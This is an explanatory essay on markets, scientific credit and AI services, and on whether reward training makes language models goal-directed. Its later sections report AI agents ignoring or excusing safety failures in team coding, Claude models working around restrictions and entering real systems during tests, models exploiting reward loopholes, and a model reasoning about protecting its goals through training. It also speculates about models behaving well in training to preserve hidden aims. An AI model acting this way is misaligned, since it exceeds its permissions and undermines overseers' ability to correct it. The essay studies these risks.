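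Scientists rely on standards of merit as traders rely on prices. Polanyi listed plausibility, originality and scientific value. A result's scientific value depends on its accuracy, its importance to the rest of science and how interesting its subject is. No scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but each can judge the fields next to their own, and these overlaps keep standards roughly the same from astronomy to medicine.

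This makes science a weaker example than the market of a group without a common goal. The helpers all want to finish the puzzle, and scientists largely agree on what good work looks like, even if nobody plans the whole. Their agreement can also make them ignore findings. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that, if correct, would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. Physicists told Polanyi they could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the results or bothered to repeat the work. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing, but he accepted that the same habit would sometimes suppress good work.

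### How credit divides the work

Shared standards could lead everybody to the same promising idea. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) argues that a community may need some members to work on ideas that look less promising. For example, a few geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physics seemed to rule it out.

Suppose ten scientists are looking for a drug that kills strain K. They could screen soil bacteria for natural compounds or design a molecule on a computer. Screening has at most a 60% chance of success however many people work on it, and design at most a 30% chance. Each extra scientist on a method halves the distance to its maximum:

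screening: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)
design: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ᵐ)

Here n scientists work on screening and m on design. Like Kitcher, we assume for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so the chance that one of them succeeds is the sum of their separate chances.

Scientists who care only about the truth, and judge each method on its own merits, will all choose screening, which gives them a chance of just under 60% of finding the drug. The tenth screener adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to that chance, whereas a first designer would add 15 points.

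Now suppose that the scientists care only about winning a prize, and that if a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win. Starting with everyone on screening, each scientist compares the two methods:

| Screening | Design | A screener's chance of the prize | The same scientist's chance after switching | Chance that someone finds the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6.0% | 15.0% | 59.9% |
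| 9 | 1 | 6.7% | 11.3% | 74.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 7.5% | 8.8% | 82.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 8.5% | 7.0% | 85.8% |

The switching stops at seven and three, when nobody can gain by moving. The best possible split, with five or six people screening, would give 87.2%. The prize-seekers therefore do almost as well as possible and far better than the truth-seekers, although none of them is trying to help the group. Truth-seekers could reach the best split if they aimed at the community's success, but some of them would have to agree to work on the method they thought worse.

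Real science has a similar prize. Under its "priority rule", the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, however close the others were. Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this rule is especially good at dividing resources among research programmes for the benefit of society.

Credit doesn't always have this effect. Suppose 100 scientists all use screening, and each method needs 30 people to reach its maximum chance of success. On Kitcher's curve for such cases, a single scientist who switched to design would have a 0.1% chance of the prize, against 0.6% for staying with screening, so nobody switches. A laboratory head who moved ten people to design at once would give each of them a chance of about 0.8%. Kitcher concludes, with some amusement, that a little autocracy in laboratories may be good for science.

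The scientists in his model also know each method's chance of success and how many colleagues are using it, which real scientists can only guess. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon changed the models' behaviour considerably by slightly weakening two key assumptions. They doubt that the models support such confidence in the priority rule. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) adds that the case for the rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated. If many first results are wrong, it is a mistake to give so little credit to the people who check them. The models are good evidence that credit can produce a sensible division of labour, but not that it usually does.

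### Whose goals guide the group

A critic of goal-free AI can point out that the members of all these groups have goals. Companies want tin because their customers want cans, and Kitcher's scientists want a prize. No member has the overall aim, but prices and credit combine the members' separate aims. On this view, prices would have nothing to measure without those goals.

The usual reply is that AI services could respond to human demand in the same way, as Drexler proposes. Gode and Sunder's programs show this is possible in a simple market, because the experimenters supplied all the values the programs acted on.

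Scientific communities are harder to imitate. An engineer who rewarded AI agents for beating one another to a discovery would be giving them an outcome goal, and agents that care about winning might hide results or sabotage rivals. But a ministry with ten copies of a model wouldn't need them to care about winning. It could assign five copies to each of two methods and do slightly better than agents competing for a prize. It would need estimates of each method's chances of success, which a predictor could supply. Polanyi would object that a central authority can't use what the individual workers know. For a long project, the ministry would have to let the copies report what they found and then change how it divided them between the methods.

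### Harms without a price and topics without credit

A farmer who buys antibiotics pays the supplier but not the patient who later catches a resistant infection. Hayek's can maker could safely ignore why the price of tin changed, because the price reflected everything relevant about the supply. But if the price of antibiotics leaves out the harm to patients, a farmer who follows only prices will never learn of it.

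New antibiotics have the opposite problem, a large benefit that hardly anyone pays for. A new drug is most valuable if hospitals keep it in reserve, but then its maker sells very little of it. Suppose developing one costs $400 million. Hospitals would buy 5,000 courses a year at $2,000 each, or $100 million over ten years, so the company would lose $300 million. If farms would pay $600 million over the same period, selling to them as well would turn the loss into a $300 million profit, but it would help bacteria become resistant. Because people who will need the drug in 2045 can't bid for it now, the market favours selling it to farms even though that ruins it, and otherwise favours not developing it.

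The ministry could instead pay the company $50 million a year to keep the drug available, however little of it hospitals used. That would cover its development cost in eight years. But officials would first have to decide how much the drug mattered. Competing companies could then find a cheap way to make it.

Scientific credit can also leave useful work neglected. A survey of bacteria in pig barns may be useful to the ministry, but it would score badly on originality and on importance to the rest of science. Polanyi's criteria don't include usefulness, and he called the aim of guiding science towards public welfare "impossible and indeed nonsensical". AI services that chose their work by what scientists find exciting would probably neglect such surveys too.

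### Teams of AI agents

Recent experiments with AI agents show how work can go undone because no member of a group takes it on. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both on the 100 test patients. Since 28 of them had sepsis, the program had to treat at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, and sending a patient home cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445.

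Stronger models don't reliably make safer teams. On one task, a single agent wrote the whole program in some runs, and in others a project manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.7 the gap was 36 points, and with two older models it was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

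Srinivasan and colleagues explain much of the sepsis gap by diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they more often ignored the problem, made excuses or left it to somebody else. Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. Two other changes worked better. In one, the manager named a coder as safety lead, with permission to fix any part of the program. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught:

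| | Improvement | Improvement left after accounting for testing, discovering and fixing problems |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

The lead helped mostly by getting agents to check the program and try to fix the problems they found. The specification hardly changed how often agents checked, and seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts of the program. The evidence for this explanation is weaker on the news task, and Anthropic made all the models.

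Appointing a safety lead is a promising fix for bounded services, because the lead's assigned goal covers the whole system but ends with the project. But here everyone already knew which harm to look for. A lead appointed to make sure the ministry's hospital plan worked might test every part of the plan and never think of farms.

The members of those teams were supposed to want the same thing. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different user. In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a nightly computing allowance. For example, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens of output but had only 100 million between them. Teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5. A single coordinator serving everybody achieved 64% and 32%, respectively. With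 Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size, but a lead isn't always necessary. In another setting, programmers' agents competed to get fixes into a software release before a deadline. Teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value, and the coordinator achieved over 90%. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's order of priority and had a lead drop the last fix, teams reached 97%. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without the lead.

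That result fits Hayek's argument better than the poor team scores suggest. The agents had lacked a common measure of importance, and prices couldn't provide one because nobody had to pay for computing in these experiments. But a release manager had decided what mattered and set the order of priority.

### Giving people budgets to spend on AI services

People have begun to build markets for AI agents. Paliskara and colleagues cite Magentic Marketplace, an open-source environment from 2025 for studying them. If the researchers' agents had to bid for computing, its price would rise until total demand fell to 100 million tokens. Researchers with work due in the morning would outbid those who could wait. An administrator would still have to give each researcher a budget, and equal budgets would give a student's practice run as much weight as a forecast of an outbreak.

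Markets also work better when participants differ. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that agents given the same traffic warning in an experiment kept avoiding the emptier road. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent did. The paper attributes this to the agents running on similar models and receiving the same information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents left some capacity unused. For two of the models, groups did better when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one, even though the agents chose each service about as often overall in both cases. Similarly, if tin became more expensive, a hundred copies of one purchasing program might all order aluminium on the same morning.

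The ministry could get some variety by giving small budgets to twenty people with different jobs, including vets, pharmacists and water engineers, and letting each buy whatever AI services they liked. They would probably spend most of the money on ideas that failed. But only one of them would have to suspect the farms, and that person could order the swabs without persuading the others.

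## Does training on outcomes turn predictors into goal-directed searchers?

Most of the AI services those twenty people could buy would run on language models that began as text predictors. Developers then trained these models further by rewarding answers that people liked or that passed a program's check. That training may only make a predictor produce its better answers more often, or it may produce a system that searches for ways to hit a target and keeps pursuing it after the task ends. In the second case, the ministry would have bought an agent without intending to.

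### From predicting text to earning rewards

Write π(x) for the probability that a model gives to a text x. Training for prediction adjusts the model to maximise

E[log π(x)], where x comes from human writing

Reward training adjusts it to maximise

E[r(x)], where x comes from the model itself

A predictor does best by matching how often people write each thing. If 30% of reports on resistance recommend rapid testing, it should give that recommendation a 30% probability. A model trained on reward alone does best by always writing whatever scores highest. If reports that recommend rapid testing earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0.99, it should recommend rapid testing every time.

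Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. In practice, it makes a model's writing more repetitive and less fluent. The usual remedy is to charge the model for drifting away from the original predictor, π₀:

J = E[r(x)] − β · E[log(π(x)/π₀(x))]

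The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. The number β sets the price of moving. The best possible model under this objective has a simple form, which takes four steps to derive:

1. Put everything under one average: J = −β · E[log π(x) − log π₀(x) − r(x)/β].
2. Define a new distribution π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
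3. Substitute it: J = −β · E[log(π(x)/π\*(x))] + β log Z.
4. The remaining average is the divergence of π from π\*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Nothing the model does can change β log Z, so J is highest when π = π\*.

Ideal reward training would therefore multiply the original predictor's probability for each output by exp(reward/β), then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

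Suppose that one output in ten from the original model recommends swabbing pigs and earns 1, and that the rest earn 0. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is e², or 7.4, so the new probability is 0.74/(0.74 + 0.9), or about 0.45. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a recommendation that the original model made only once in a million outputs:

| β | Multiplier | New probability, starting from 0.1 | New probability, starting from one in a million |
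|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.000007 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.94 | 0.00015 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | almost 1 | 0.998 |

"Training on outcomes" can mean several things, depending on what r rewards. Rewarding correct answers to maths problems is close to an accuracy objective, because the right answer is settled before the model writes anything, and the answer's effects on the world can't change its score. A reward based on human ratings depends on how a text affects its reader, which Bengio and colleagues regard as pressure to steer people. A reward for fewer infections would depend on what happened in the hospitals. LawZero's consequence invariance rules out rewards for ratings or infections.

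### A reweighted predictor or a searcher?

On one view, the formula shows that a reward-trained model is still a predictor. Korbak and colleagues treat the reward as evidence and the training as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior. Filtering the original model's outputs could produce the same results. At β = 0.2, an official would keep every draft that recommends swabbing pigs and only one in 148 of the others. About 94% of the kept drafts would recommend swabbing, as in the table. This filtering does not give the model a desire to see pigs swabbed.

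The opposing view is that filtering is a search. The official generates drafts, tests each against a target and keeps the ones that pass. A trained model has to do the equivalent without generating the drafts that fail. If it nearly always produces a plan that used to appear once in a million attempts, something inside it must locate that plan. It might just have memorized what earned a reward on familiar problems, but on a new problem it needs a general method of finding what works, which could well be a search.

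Both sides can accept the equation, because it specifies how often each output should appear, not how the network produces it. It is also a weak guide to real training. Hubinger and colleagues note that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping the training early. Some developers omit the penalty, and those who use one may set β very low. At β = 0.001, the formula would multiply the odds of a rewarded answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits, so almost nothing of the original probabilities would remain at the optimum.

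### What the original predictor loses

Early evidence suggested that models trained to act become worse at predicting. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictors Llama 2 and OLMo with versions tuned using human preferences. The tuned versions were worse at predicting the next word in nine collections of text, including conversations with chat assistants. They remained worse even after further training on those same collections.

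The tuned models were much better at predicting themselves. When continuing their own text, they gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the originals. Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, for a tuned model, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60% of the answers to a prompt. Such phrases tended to come in the same order, like the headings of an outline. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps a model write long texts, since anything that acts over many steps must be able to rely on its own later steps.

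This fits either view, because reweighting concentrates probability too. The models are also old, and their tuning included more than rewards. But if the trade-off persists, a ministry shouldn't assume that the assistant that writes its best plans also gives its best forecasts. Li and colleagues suggest combining separate models for predicting and acting, which is roughly what LawZero does with its Predictor and scaffold.

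### Does reward training add abilities?

If reward training only reweights the answers a model can already produce, it should not let the model solve problems that the original could never solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after reward training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, for mathematics, programming and image-based problems.

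The reward-trained models did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts rose to tens or hundreds. On one set of science and maths problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, reward training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

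An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a test has two questions, one about hospitals and one about farms:

| | Original model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of answering the hospital question in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of answering the farm question in one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average score with one attempt | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average score with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

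The ideal formula doesn't predict this loss. At β = 0.2 it would raise the chance of answering the farm question from 1% to 60%. But real training can reward only answers that the model produces. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per question in their controlled experiments. A model with a 1% chance of success would get all eight wrong 92% of the time. With 32 answers, the chance of getting them all wrong falls to 72%. Yue and colleagues found that using 32 answers helped slightly, though the original model still did better in the end. They suggest poor exploration as one possible cause of the narrowing.

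Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the original model was to produce the reward-trained model's answers. On two competition problems, it gave those answers about as high a probability as its own more typical ones. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, did expand the range of problems a model could solve. They conclude that reward training, as practised then, drew on reasoning the original model already had.

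Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers, because a model can reason badly and still reach the right answer, especially if it has a thousand tries. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to check the reasoning several times.

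By that measure, a reward-trained model stayed ahead of its original on two sets of competition problems, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was clearest on the 2025 problems, which came out after the original model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and the model showed no improvement on the science and maths set, which contains many physics problems with free-form answers. Its reward training had used only maths problems with whole-number answers.

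Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding answers can improve reasoning that nobody grades. Suppose good reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and bad reasoning 20% of the time, and the model reasons well in 30% of its attempts. Its average reward is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

Attempts with good reasoning score 0.49 above the average and those with bad reasoning score 0.21 below it, so training that favours above-average attempts will make good reasoning more common. The paper acknowledges that this fails if an error in the model's thinking happens to produce right answers, because training would then reinforce the error.

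The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Making good reasoning more common is still reweighting, and a model that doesn't reason correctly in 1,024 attempts might do so in a million. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a guessed program would rarely pass all its tests. When Yue and colleagues read the original model's answers to the hardest competition problems it had solved, they found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. That sample is small, but Wen and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because they compared only one pair of models and used a small model as the judge.

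Any limit on what reward training can add may depend on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reward training with a curriculum can go beyond the original model. Claude also produced a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem that no mathematician had known, so any limit set by the original predictor must be very high. Whether or not the original model already had the ability, a method that turns a one-in-a-thousand success into a reliable one gives users something they didn't have in practice.

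### Persistence within a task

A system can be able to do something and still not bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's abilities for a given goal:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring several blocks with an unreliable ruler. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and a model that measures as well as its abilities allow would reach 18 cm. If it actually reaches 17 cm, it gains 2 of the possible 3 cm, so its goal-directedness is 2/3. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately.

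Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the only job. One model measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. These models stopped too early, a failure in deciding when an answer is good enough.

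The tests date from spring 2025 and left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions. The tests also measured only effort towards the goal in the prompt. METR's results on long tasks suggest that models have become much more persistent since then.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, as it navigated grids with walls to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the grid had a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from human writing that keys matter in games. If so, this learned sense of what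 matters was competing with its assigned goal.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, with roughly 70% accuracy. About 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been correct, so many of its errors look like sensible steps based on an inaccurate map. A second network could predict the model's next five moves in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. This is moderately good evidence that the model plans a few steps ahead. But the researchers could change its moves only by altering its internal activity in every layer at once, so they haven't established that the map guides its choices.

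Incidents in 2026 showed the trouble that persistence can cause. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal this. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case, and that a search of 481 million found no others.

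A configuration error can't explain every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. In October, Anthropic reported unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of those cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, though Anthropic called the impact minimal.

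These reports are strong evidence that current models can pursue an assigned task past obstacles, including ones people put there on purpose. They don't show that reward training is the cause, because nobody ran the same tests on the original predictors. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* comes closer to showing this. It describes four games with hidden loopholes, which models trained for reward often learned to exploit without being told to.

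A deadline is therefore too weak a limit for a ministry that buys bounded services, because a planner can still do damage before its target expires. If a hospital refuses to share its records, the planner needs to treat the refusal as final, but a reward for finishing the report gives it an incentive to look for another way to get them.

### Aims that outlast a task

None of those incidents required an aim that continued after the test. Reward training usually scores one task at a time, so an aim about what happens next month earns a model no extra reward, and it would reduce the reward if it took effort away from the task. But if the aim doesn't reduce reward, training doesn't select against it. A model with such an aim might also behave well in training to keep the aim from being changed, and its scores would look the same as those of a model without the aim.

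What a model learns from one reward can spread to other tasks. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The model played against a cooperative opponent and learned to betray it. On other tests, such as how it would divide money with a stranger, the model was consistently more selfish than before the training.

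This design is better than most because it compares the same model before and after the rewards. But a disposition to be selfish in each new game is different from a plan carried from one game to the next. A ministry's planner with a similar disposition might favour its own department in every report without aiming at anything beyond that report.

One sign of wider aims is the preference for certain tasks that Marks and colleagues found with their coin-toss test. Anthropic has also described test cases in which a model pursued a motive of its own against a user's instructions, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. In October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research reported that a model called GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo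 warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

The GLM-5.3 report is the most relevant because the model was considering effects beyond its current task. But occasional reasoning like this is far from a stable aim that guides behaviour across many tasks. The evidence shows that trained models can have lasting aims, but not that reward training usually produces them. It is less reassuring about future models, because developers are training models on longer tasks, and a model working on a six-month project would benefit from an aim that lasts six months.

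### Better judgement of what matters

Critics who say that only a goal-directed agent can find what matters would expect reward training to improve a model's choice of questions. There was little sign of this in the reward-trained agents in EurekaBench. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may even hinder open-ended research, where the useful idea is often one that a model rarely produces. If one draft in a hundred mentions farms and the graders reward thorough work on hospitals, training will tend to eliminate drafts that mention farms.

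A simple explanation is that the rewards train a model to answer questions but not to choose them, because a program can check a proof or run a test only after somebody has stated the problem. The model does learn which steps are worth trying once it has a question, and that is a large part of relevance. Wen and colleagues' physics result suggests that even this skill may not carry over to a different kind of problem.

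Developers could use human ratings to reward good questions directly. The model would learn what its raters find promising and pick up their blind spots. Ratings are also noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which people comparing texts agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Judging whether a line of research will matter is surely harder than judging which of two texts is better.

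The ministry could base the model's reward on the number of resistant infections over the next ten years. That would favour a model that took the farms into account, even if every rater had considered them irrelevant. But it would give the model only one score per decade, and it would train the model to prefer one state of the world to another. The reward would also favour other ways of lowering the official count, such as persuading hospitals to test fewer patients.
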